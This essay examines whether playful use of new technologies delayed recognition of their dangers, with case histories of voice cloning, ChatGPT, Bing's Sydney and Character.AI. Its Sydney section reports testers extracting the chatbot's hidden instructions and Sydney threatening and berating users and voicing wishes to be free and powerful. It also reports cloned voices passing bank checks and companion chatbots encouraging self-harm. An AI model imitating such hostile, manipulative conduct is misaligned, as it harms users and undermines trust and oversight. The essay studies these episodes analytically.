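Two years after its crazy weekend, ElevenLabs still relied on users' word that they had permission to clone a voice. It did more to protect famous people. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it blocks the cloning of celebrities and public figures, and uses both software and staff to look for violations. Bad publicity about Watson and Biden may well have encouraged that policy, which would support the alerting claim. But the publicity was about famous voices, and blocking celebrity clones does not protect private individuals such as a teenager in New Hampshire.

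Legislators have also focused on people who earn a living from their voices. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects people against strangers who clone their voices for profit, and Public Citizen calls it an essential safeguard for artists, gig workers and everyday users. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on copied voices and likenesses, was still before Congress in May 2026, when *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, announced a new draft.

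### A lag of one year

| | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First popular playful use | February 2023 | The presidents craze |
| First specific expert warning | November 2016 | Borges Rey on recordings as evidence; Schneier on phone calls six months later |
| First documented serious harm | 2019 | Theft from the British energy company |
| First binding response | February 2024 | The FCC's ruling on automated calls |

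The craze for cloned voices cannot have delayed the warnings or hidden the first thefts, because it came years after both. Regulators had more than four years between the theft and the ruling, and the public was playing with cloned voices only in the last year. An audience laughed at the VoCo demonstration, but that is very different from large numbers of people using the software for fun. Counting from that demonstration is the only way to argue for a longer playful phase, and it would make the lag about seven years.

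The FCC's ruling came a year after the craze, as the alerting claim would predict, but another explanation is at least as good. Cheap voice cloning reached comedians, trolls and political operatives at about the same time, and the FCC acted once somebody had used it on voters.

### Does knowing about it help?

If Lyrebird was right, people who know that software can copy voices should be harder to fool. Hassan's letters quote a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, which concluded that people are "poorly equipped" to detect cloned voices. Listeners in the study correctly identified a cloned voice as AI only about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than chance, even though they knew that some of the voices were artificial.

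Kimberly Mai and colleagues at University College London had tested awareness more directly in 2023. They played real and artificial speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people. The listeners detected 73 per cent of the fakes, and hearing examples of fake speech beforehand improved their performance only slightly. Neither experiment closely matches a distress call, because people may do better with a voice they know well, or worse when the voice is screaming for help. Still, both suggest that awareness does little to help people detect fake speech.

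There is even less evidence about financial losses. Nobody seems to have compared the losses of people who had heard of voice cloning with those of people who hadn't, and the FBI did not record AI as a category before 2025, so its figures show no trend. In 2024 police in Merrimack County, New Hampshire, investigated dozens of reports of scam calls that allegedly used AI voices. The callers had deceived at least two residents, one of whom paid $5,000. Most of the others had apparently seen through the call, but they may have done so by phoning the relative being impersonated, not because they knew about voice cloning. Victims may also be too embarrassed to report such calls.

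Banks are a tougher test of the alerting claim, because they employ people to read warnings like Schneier's. In February 2023 a Vice reporter used a clone of his own voice to get past a bank's voice check. In November 2024, more than seven years after Schneier's post, the BBC reported that a clone of a customer's voice had again passed bank security checks.

Awareness seems to protect people mainly when they turn it into a habit. A marketing professor who studies voice and persuasion advises families to agree on a safe word, because a familiar voice lowers our defences (Arshad, 2026, *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping*). Huffman suggests making a call yourself instead of trusting the one you received. Either habit can work against a perfect clone, because nobody has to hear the difference. Robinson predicted in 2017 that people would cope with faked voices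 by finding other ways to check.

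## ChatGPT and Bing's Sydney

In February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, OpenAI warned people about a much weaker program called GPT-2, and many experts laughed. GPT-2 was a language model, trained on a huge amount of text to predict which words come next, and it could continue whatever a user typed. OpenAI showed off a fluent news report that GPT-2 had produced about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The company said it would hold back the full model because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and it released a version about a twelfth of the size.

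Newspapers described GPT-2 as an AI too dangerous to release. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, jokingly asked on Twitter whether people should stop having babies, since any new human might also spread fake news. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, titled a blog post *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. The jokes reflected a serious complaint that OpenAI was getting publicity for a danger outsiders couldn't check. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

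A month later people were playing with GPT-2 in AI Dungeon, a text adventure where players could type any action and the model would continue the story. Mitchell (2022) argues in *Repetition and Defamiliarization in AI Dungeon and Project December* that AI Dungeon let players enjoy the model uncritically, while another game, Project December, drew their attention to how strange the machine was. So any effect of play may depend partly on how a designer presents the technology. But both games had far smaller audiences than ChatGPT.

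### A sandwich in a video recorder

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people signed up in five days. Roose (2022) noted in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* that the underlying technology wasn't strictly new, because it upgraded a 2020 model called GPT-3. The novelty was a free, simple web page where anyone could use it.

Many of the shared conversations were stunts. The most popular was a passage in the style of the King James Bible on how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a video recorder. According to Gizmodo's *The world learns robots can write poems*, the programmer who posted it wrote that he "simply cannot be cynical" about a technology that could do that. Another user asked for an explanation of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, in the voice of a man who keeps boasting about the size of his pumpkins.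 The New Republic enjoyed Romantic odes to basketball players and called ChatGPT "a diverting way to spend a few minutes".

Two writers called ChatGPT a toy outright. On 7 December The Atlantic published Bogost (2022), *ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think*. Its subtitle, as recorded in Language Log's *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, was "Treat it like a toy, not a tool". ChatGPT had written the first three paragraphs, a trick Bogost admitted in the article was already tired a week after the release, as Pixel Envy's *ChatGPT Is a Smart Computer’s Impression of a Know-It-All* shows. The Spectator's *ChatGPT* (2022) called it "a marvellously clever toy".

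Bogost and the Spectator's columnist both used "toy" as a warning about ChatGPT's false answers, which they had found by playing with it. Bogost argued, in a line that Willison (2023) later highlighted, that language models are "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones", good for playing with text and bad for finding things out. The columnist had asked for an essay on race in Ursula Le Guin's novels and received a plausible one that relied on a hero being white, though he has red-brown skin in the book.

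The Spectator used the same word to opposite effect about a larger danger, denying that ChatGPT was a leap of any sort towards artificial general intelligence. It compared the excitement to that over Richard Branson's much-postponed space flights. Roose was less sure, and in a column that ended with "We are not ready," he thought ChatGPT might be the start of mass unemployment or just a nifty tool for students and Twitter jokers.

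### Wrong answers and school essays

On 5 December, five days after ChatGPT's release, the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow temporarily banned answers written with it and threatened sanctions against users who posted them. Platformer's *The promise and the peril of ChatGPT* quotes the moderators' explanation that the answers were often wrong, looked right and took no effort to produce. The newsletter's writer had been using ChatGPT for what he called "dumb fun", including a character tagline for Sonic the Hedgehog, but he still led with the ban.

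On 22 November 2022, eight days before ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Gary Marcus wrote that nobody knew how to stop language models from insulting users, giving bad advice or making things up.

Teachers were nearly as quick. The Atlantic declared the college essay dead on 6 December. That month a philosophy professor at Furman University in South Carolina caught a student who had handed in a ChatGPT essay on David Hume. New York City's schools blocked the site on their networks in early January and lifted the ban in May.

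But people can recognise a danger in general and still fall for it. In June 2023 a federal court fined a New York lawyer $5,000 over a brief full of invented cases. Halpern (2023) quotes his explanation that he "did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases". He had trusted it with serious work, and someone who had spent an evening playing with it might have known that it made things up.

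### Ten days in February

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot based on OpenAI's technology. Only selected testers could use it. Some of them soon tricked it into revealing its instructions and Microsoft's code name for it, Sydney.

Then the chatbot began quarrelling with people. *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023) collects examples. A user named Marvin von Hagen had published the chatbot's instructions, and when it found his posts it told him that its rules were "more important than not harming you". When someone asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, it argued about whether the year was 2022, suggested that their phone had a virus, and reprimanded them for not being a good user. When an Associated Press reporter raised its mistakes, it compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin.

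The most famous conversation took place on Valentine's Day. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes spending two hours with the chatbot, asking about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and urging it to be as unfiltered as possible. It listed wishes that included being free, powerful and alive. A safety filter deleted a later response about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes. The chatbot also told Roose that it loved him and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then returned to the subject of love.

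Roose had trouble sleeping. He had thought the main problem with these models was factual error, but now he worried that they would learn to influence people and perhaps one day carry out dangerous acts of their own. His column appeared on 16 February, and the New York Times put the story on its front page. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had published its own explanation the evening before. By 17 February the company had limited users to five messages per conversation and fifty per day.

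Sydney became a joke equally fast. The Verge's headline called Bing "an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it". The technology writer Ben Thompson compared coaxing Sydney out of the search engine to playing the video game *Hades*, where each death sends you back to the start with a little more knowledge. Pirate Wires mocked Roose with an article titled *It's a chat bot Kevin*. When Microsoft imposed its limits, many users complained that the company had spoiled their fun. Microsoft seems to have been surprised, since its *The new Bing & Edge* remarked that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully envisioned.

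The same behaviour had already appeared once, and nobody had laughed or worried. On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had told her, "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, could not confirm that her transcript was genuine, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had been testing a chat feature with that name in India since late 2020. A data specialist who found the complaint three months later noted that Microsoft's representative on the forum had no idea what was going on.

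This is some of the best evidence for the alerting claim in these cases. Gupta's complaint through the proper channel achieved nothing, while people amusing themselves with the chatbot got its behaviour onto a front page in nine days. The comparison is imperfect because Roose had far more readers than Gupta, and because by February every newspaper wanted chatbot stories, though people playing with ChatGPT had created that demand.

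### A warning or a bug

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, thinks Sydney was a real warning that most people failed to heed. A model that threatens people but can't yet hurt them will look incompetent and even adorable, Gwern argues, much as a small child's threat to kill you is funny. We laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent adults, but we have no such assurance about AI. After Microsoft patched the behaviour and people set Sydney's outbursts to music and made memes of them, it was hard to take any further outburst seriously. By August 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen was posting "FREE SYDNEY".

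Others thought there was little to take seriously. Microsoft explained that chats of fifteen or more questions could confuse the model, and that it tended to copy the questioner's tone. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) read Roose's transcript as improvised theatre. That interpretation fits the transcript rather well, because Roose had asked for a dark side and the chatbot prefaced its answer with "just an experiment". The chatbot couldn't hack anything or steal any codes. On the forum LessWrong, where people had discussed dangerous AI for years, a commenter replied to *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* (2023) that Bing was scary, but in expected ways, and that even the companies' carelessness shouldn't have been much of a surprise after users had broken ChatGPT so easily.

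The best evidence for calling Sydney's behavior a product fault came from Gwern. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, Gwern guessed that Sydney was a more powerful model, GPT-4, and that Microsoft had rushed it out without the reinforcement learning from human feedback that ChatGPT had received. In this training, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained further to make the preferred kind more likely. Microsoft (2023) later confirmed that the new Bing used GPT-4. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in ChatGPT that March, after much more of this training, it was generally polite. A year later, Roose wrote in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* that the most common complaint he heard about chatbots was that they were too boring.

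So the fault could be corrected in the way that mattered to Microsoft's customers, but it is less clear how deep the correction went. Gwern reports Sydney-like characters in several later models, most strikingly in a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to be polite. Roose describes a Llama model, with no connection to Bing, ending a long rant with "I hate Kevin Roose." These models had probably picked up the character from web pages full of Sydney's transcripts and articles about them. Still, the cases suggest that the training had covered up the character without removing it.

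Karnofsky, who writes about catastrophic risks from AI, took a position between the two in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, and I think it is better than either. He guessed that the chatbot was acting out a familiar kind of story and that more training would fix this, but he was disturbed that nobody, including the company selling it, could say clearly why it behaved as it did. He expected Bing to become less weird and warned that this "might even provide false reassurance".

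If people did fail to heed a warning, play was probably not the main reason. Sydney was funny because it was powerless, and anyone who thought it could not carry out its threats was right. The laughter may have helped people forget the episode later. But immediately after it, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Bing Chat Is the Most Important Failure in AI History* found that, "Despite the fun", AI ethicists, safety researchers, sceptics and technology reporters agreed as never before that Microsoft had done a bad job.

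### From little jokes to a summit

In the following nine months, governments paid more attention to AI than they ever had. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. On 16 May Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee. To get senators' attention, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, used a trick that people had been using for fun. He opened the hearing with a recording in which a clone of his voice read remarks that ChatGPT had written.

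Two weeks later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On 30 October President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. On 1 and 2 November ministers and officials from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park in England for the first international summit on AI safety, where China was among the countries that signed a joint declaration. The Ringer's *The Year AI Conquered Our Imaginations* recalled that in January "we were all tapping away at ChatGPT, making our little jokes", and that by December the pope wanted a treaty on AI.

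All of this fits Altman's claim that people suddenly cared once they had tried ChatGPT. GPT-3 strengthens the claim because it is the closest thing here to a control. It was the same kind of technology, and developers had been able to use it since 2020, but the public hadn't tried it, and it prompted no summit or front-page alarm in the two and a half years before ChatGPT.

Not all early use of ChatGPT was playful, however. From the first week, people used it to fix code and write coursework, and a dull, free assistant that did only those things might have alarmed legislators just as much. The models were also improving quickly. The open letter, which named GPT-4, came eight days after that model's release, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of the field, left Google and began warning about machines more intelligent than people. GPT-3 was weaker than either ChatGPT or GPT-4,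 so some of the calm about it was justified. Wide access clearly hastened the political response, but nobody has found a way to determine how much of that effect was due to playful use.

### Six years of one question

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults since 2021 how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel. They can answer that they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, gives the whole series:

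| Answer (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

The latest wave, conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026, had 3,488 respondents. Nearly all the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, when it increased by 14 points. The December 2022 survey took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when the sandwich verse was circulating, and concern was almost the same as the year before.

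Too few people had tried a chatbot for the jump in worry to have come only from users who played with one and took fright. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* reports that only 14 per cent of adults had used it for entertainment, learning or work in the spring of 2023. To produce the jump by themselves, practically all of them would have had to go from unworried to worried.

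The rise in concern within groups doesn't favour first-hand experience as the explanation either. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) split the answers by how much people had heard about AI. The share who were mainly concerned rose by 16 points, to 47 per cent, among those who had heard a lot, and by 19 points, to 58 per cent, among those who had heard only a little. News coverage, job fears and talk of extinction could have reached the second group even if none of them had opened ChatGPT.

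Differences by age point the same way, at least for 2023. Lifeboat Foundation's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT*, which reproduces Pew's findings, reports that among people who had heard of ChatGPT, 29 per cent of those under 50 had used it for entertainment, compared with 10 per cent of older people. Of those aged 65 and over, 61 per cent were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 42 per cent of those under 30. Younger people were therefore more likely to play with ChatGPT and less likely to be mainly concerned about AI, as would be expected if playful use dulls concern, though they may simply be more relaxed about new technology.

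Young adults are no longer relaxed about AI, and by 2026 they were the group most likely to expect it to be bad for society and for themselves, according to *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026). Park links their growing concern to jobs. Fear of unemployment has little to do with anything Sydney wrote. Pew's question names no particular danger, so we can't tell from the answers whether people fear unemployment or machines that deceive people.

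After 2023 the series is almost flat, which counts against strong versions of both claims. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that the share of adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, and that a quarter of the users had used one for fun. Concern moved by one point over the same period. If playing with chatbots reliably frightened or soothed people, such a large increase in users should have visibly changed the level of concern, though the two effects could be cancelling each other out. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that in 2025 there was less concern in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States, although the same chatbots were popular abroad.

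### Three dangers, three sets of dates

ChatGPT has no single recognition lag, because people recognised its dangers at very different speeds.

| | False statements | Cheating | The models' own conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First popular playful use | December 2022 | December 2022 | December 2022 |
| First specific expert warning | November 2022 at the latest (Marcus) | May 2022 (on essays by GPT-3) | 1960 (Norbert Wiener) |
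| First documented serious harm | Spring 2023 (invented court cases) | December 2022 | Disputed |
| First binding response | 5 December 2022 (Stack Overflow) | January 2023 (New York City schools) | October 2023 (American reporting duty) |

Counting from AI Dungeon would make the first row start three years earlier, but for most of that time the models were too weak to write a passable essay. Attachment to chatbots, a fourth danger, has a much longer history.

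False statements and cheating were easy to recognise because anyone could check. A programmer could run the generated code and a teacher could question the student, and both had to deal with the results within days. Playful use helped people notice these problems, if only by encouraging them to try odd requests and post the failures.

The models' own conduct is different, since the worry is about what a more capable system might do against its users' wishes, and playing with a weak one can't settle that. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose people had carelessly given it, too fast for them to intervene. Sydney provided an anecdotal example of this concern, but people who already disagreed about it mostly still do, although the evidence has become more serious. In July 2026, after what Willison called OpenAI's "accidental cyberattack" on Hugging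 Face, a company that hosts AI models, Common Dreams quoted a researcher who called the incident "a quintessential warning shot".

Biden's order came eleven months after ChatGPT's release and before any serious harm that both sides accept. Among the cases so far, only New York's limits on shoe-shop X-rays had also preceded such harm. The order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human control by deception. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The European Union's rules for the most powerful models began to apply that August.

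## Companion chatbots from ELIZA to Character.AI

The warning that people would grow attached to chatbots is fifty years old, and it came from the man who wrote the first famous one. In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations without understanding any of them. ELIZA searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a pattern that belonged to that word, and put one of the pieces into a prepared reply. One of Weizenbaum's examples was this pair:

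- Pattern: (0 YOU 0 ME)
- Reply: (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

One of ELIZA's rules matched any run of words before "you" and between "you" and "me". If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA split the sentence into "it seems that", "you", "hate" and "me", then used the third piece in its reply, "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed something like "Please go on" or went back to an earlier remark.

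ELIZA's best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because therapists can seem ignorant of the world without seeming stupid. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

DOCTOR was easy to show off. Copies spread to other universities, and in some circles it became a plaything. Weizenbaum was alarmed by how people took to it. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients, and one group estimated that a computer could handle several hundred patients an hour. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum wrote that a short exposure to a simple program could induce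 "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He argued that computers should never take over work that depends on respect, understanding and love between people, however well they imitate these qualities.

Weizenbaum learned this by watching people play with a demonstration program, which fits the alerting claim, but he persuaded few of his colleagues. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", called the book "moralistic and incoherent". There was also little to act on, because for nearly forty years after the book came out, no chatbot was good enough to keep large numbers of people company.

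### Why a friend could launch before a doctor

Around 2020 the Google engineer Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot as a side project. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind today's language models, joined him, and the two wanted to release it, but Google refused. According to a later lawsuit, whose papers accompany Garcia's *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), the company cited its safety and fairness policies. Shazeer gave a different explanation in *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview with Sarah Wang of the venture capital firm a16z, saying that large companies faced "too much brand risk" ever to launch anything fun.

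By then, Google's own researchers had described a danger much like the one Weizenbaum saw. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, and seven colleagues warned in a paper that applications built to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". Gebru says Google fired her in the dispute over publishing it. Shazeer co-wrote a 2022 paper on Google's chatbot that, according to the plaintiffs, named safety as the first challenge.

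Shazeer and De Freitas left Google in late 2021 and opened Character.AI to the public about a year later, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Users could talk to characters based on celebrities or fictional heroes, or make up their own. By 2023 the service had millions of daily users, who spent an average of two hours a day on it.

In the interview Shazeer said the company had started with chatbot friends because they could launch fast. A chatbot doctor would take much longer, because its makers would have to be extremely careful about false information. "It's just entertainment, it makes things up," Shazeer said of a chatbot friend, and he called that a feature. He asked Wang what standard she would hold a comic book to.

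This is unusually direct evidence that calling something entertainment can lower the standard of care. Hobby drones needed an exemption from Congress, but Character.AI needed no outside approval. The developer classed his own product as something that needs little checking, and he could have done so even if every American parent had been afraid of chatbots. Treating a technology as entertainment can therefore make it more dangerous without delaying recognition of the danger.

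Shazeer was right that false information is more dangerous from a chatbot doctor, which could kill someone by inventing a drug dose, than from a chatbot friend that makes up a story about a dragon. But Weizenbaum's secretary had started confiding in ELIZA without believing anything false about it. The risk from confiding is probably greater with a friend than with a doctor, since people see a doctor for a few minutes and keep a friend for years. Shazeer told Wang that it was very important for the product to feel human. The friend looked safe because he had compared it with a doctor by the risk of false information, which matters most in a doctor.

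The distinction between doctors and friends did not last on the platform. Some characters presented themselves as psychologists, therapists and doctors, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026).

Shazeer's remark is limited evidence on its own. He made it a year after the launch, to a firm that had led a $150 million investment in the company, and it may oversimplify the decision. He also wanted a hugely popular product that would justify building bigger models. OpenAI released ChatGPT just as quickly without calling it entertainment, which suggests that a company eager to launch can usually find some other reason to do so.

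### A death in Florida

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that within a couple of months he was addicted to it and believed he was in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and quit basketball, and his schoolwork suffered. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the chatbot. The therapist diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and thought social media was the cause. Sewell died by suicide on 28 February 2024.

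In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google. She told a Senate subcommittee that hers was the first American lawsuit to accuse an AI company of wrongful death over a suicide. In the complaint, she objected to the sexual content of some conversations and to the app's design. She alleged that the app did not verify users' ages or let them exclude indecent material, and that many characters insisted they were real people.

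The company defended its characters as fiction. Chats carried a notice that everything the characters said was made up, and the company has maintained that user-created characters are for entertainment. In court, the defendants compared talking to a character with talking to computer-controlled figures in a video game, which American law protects as free expression. They could also point to cases about *Dungeons & Dragons*, a role-playing game that a Kentucky mother had unsuccessfully blamed for her son's suicide.

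In the 1980s many Americans believed that *Dungeons & Dragons* was driving teenagers to suicide, but researchers never found good evidence for it. People who said it was only a game were right. Many Character.AI users were presumably doing much the same thing, making up stories with a chatbot that could keep going as long as they liked.

But a chatbot, unlike a rulebook, can answer a child in distress, and it can answer badly. The notice telling users that the characters were not real also addressed the wrong problem, since Weizenbaum's secretary had known the same about ELIZA all along.

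On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She wrote that the defendants had not explained how a chatbot's output resembled a game in the ways that matter, and that she was not prepared to call it speech at that stage. She also held that the app counted as a product for claims about its design rather than the ideas in the conversations, which makes its maker liable for defects. The entertainment label did not get the case dismissed, but at this stage the judge had to assume the plaintiff's allegations were true, without testing them.

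No court has tested them since. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle several families' cases, without disclosing terms or admitting liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case.

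### From an inquiry to an auction

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots and limited harm to children. Garcia testified to the Senate five days later.

On 13 October California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. The law exempts video game characters only if they cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm or sex. Calling a product a game is therefore not enough to exempt it, which avoids the weakness of the American exemption for hobby drones. New York had passed a shorter law in May.

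At the end of October, Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters, a step it said went further than its competitors had gone. The ban took full effect in late November. Lawyers for the families told Fortune that they worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect children who had become dependent. Their worry was reasonable, because when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in early 2023, some adult users grieved so badly that volunteers on its Reddit forum posted suicide-prevention resources.

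Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had attributed its failure to high development costs. Like the closure of Sora, the bankruptcy is poor evidence that anybody had acted on a danger, because it had several causes.

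The sale then raised a new problem because the company's assets included its users' conversations. In October a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers, and in November a group of 42 tried to block the sale. Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the attorneys general counted more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

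On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs, a newly formed company, offered more than $32 million for the platform, and Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. Smirks and Pangs plans to keep the service running and will not receive the accounts of under-18s. Both sales still need court approval, and the hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

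### How much of the harm chatbots cause

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, which advises the state's legislature, reviewed the research in August 2026. Its review, *AI Chatbots* (2026), found little scientific evidence that any design feature of chatbots causes emotional harm across the population, but growing evidence of a correlation. Most studies have small or unrepresentative samples and last only days or weeks. Chatbots also change so often that a finding from 2022 may not apply to the same product in 2024.

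In one study, researchers collected more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long use of chatbots had done them severe psychological harm. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 per cent. But all 19 took part because they believed they had been harmed, so the study can't show how often chatbots harm people or how these users would have fared without one.

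Individual tragedies can't settle the matter either. American teenagers die by suicide at a rate of several per 100,000 a year, so among 2.1 million of them we would expect dozens of suicides a year even if chatbots had no effect, and a real effect could go unnoticed in that number. Chatbots may also do some good. JCOTS cites small studies in which they reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety, and one in which the benefit was clear after two months but negligible after three.

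Two of the findings give conflicting evidence about how much the entertainment label matters. In a study of adolescent mental health emergencies, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 per cent of the time and companion chatbots only 22.2 per cent. A lower standard of care could explain the gap, but so might companion chatbots' tendency to stay in character. In a British survey of teenagers, however, 78 per cent of those using AI companions preferred ChatGPT, which is not sold as a fictional friend. OpenAI now faces lawsuits much like Garcia's, including one over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, and denies responsibility. If an assistant sold for homework and office work can do the same harm, the entertainment label explains only part of that harm.

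JCOTS concluded that the distinction between companions and other chatbots is not meaningful for policy and recommended rules on design features that would cover both. It also advised Virginia to legislate without waiting for better evidence, because companies hold most of the data and have not shown enough commitment to safety on their own. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws.

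### Known and discounted

The dates depend on whether the clock starts with companion chatbots anywhere or with Character.AI.

| | Companion chatbots anywhere | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|
| First popular playful use | 2014 (Microsoft's Xiaoice, in China) | Autumn 2022 |
| First specific expert warning | 1976 (Weizenbaum) | 1976 (Weizenbaum) |
| First documented serious harm | March 2023 (report of a death in Belgium; cause disputed) | February 2024 (Setzer's death; cause never tried in court) |
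| First binding response | February 2023 (Italy's order against Replika) | May 2025 (New York's law) |

Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's makers to stop processing Italians' data, partly because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people. In Belgium, a man died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot named Eliza on another app.

Both events were in the news months before Shazeer compared his product to a comic book. He may not have read about either, but he had worked at Google when its researchers were warning about machines that imitate people, and he knew that Google would not release his chatbot. The people who built Character.AI had heard about the danger, so play did not hide it from them, but the idea that they were making entertainment gave them a reason to discount it.

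There is less evidence that play slowed governments. American legislators acted about two and a half years after Character.AI's launch, and little more than six months after Garcia's lawsuit made the danger widely known. Replika, which presented itself more as a caring friend than as a game, offers a rough comparison. It had been available for over five years when Italy acted, though for much of that time it conversed too poorly to keep many people interested.

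Parents were in a different position from either group. Sewell's knew that something was wrong, confiscated his phone and took him to a professional, who suspected the wrong technology. The adults trying to help him did not know how much time he spent with the chatbot, but nobody in that account dismissed it as harmless fun. If they had looked the app up, they would have found it listed as suitable for a child of 12.

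## What experiments show about enjoyment, familiarity and judged danger

None of the six histories can show what people would have thought of a technology if they had first encountered it at work instead of at play. Experiments come closer, because researchers can give information or an experience to one group but not another, then compare how dangerous each group thinks the technology is. These experiments provide fairly good evidence that seeing the good in something makes it seem safer, though the effect is modest. The evidence on familiarity is more mixed.

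### Dread and novelty

This research began with surveys. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues questioned 76 people from an Oregon civic group, the League of Women Voters, about 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to skiing. Each participant judged either the risks or the benefits of these, then scored all 30 on nine seven-point scales, such as how new the risk was, how well scientists understood it, and whether people could think about it calmly or felt dread.

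The nine scores fell into two clusters. One, which psychologists call dread risk, covers hazards that frighten people and seem likely to kill them. The other, unknown risk, covers hazards that are new, slow to show their effects and poorly understood.

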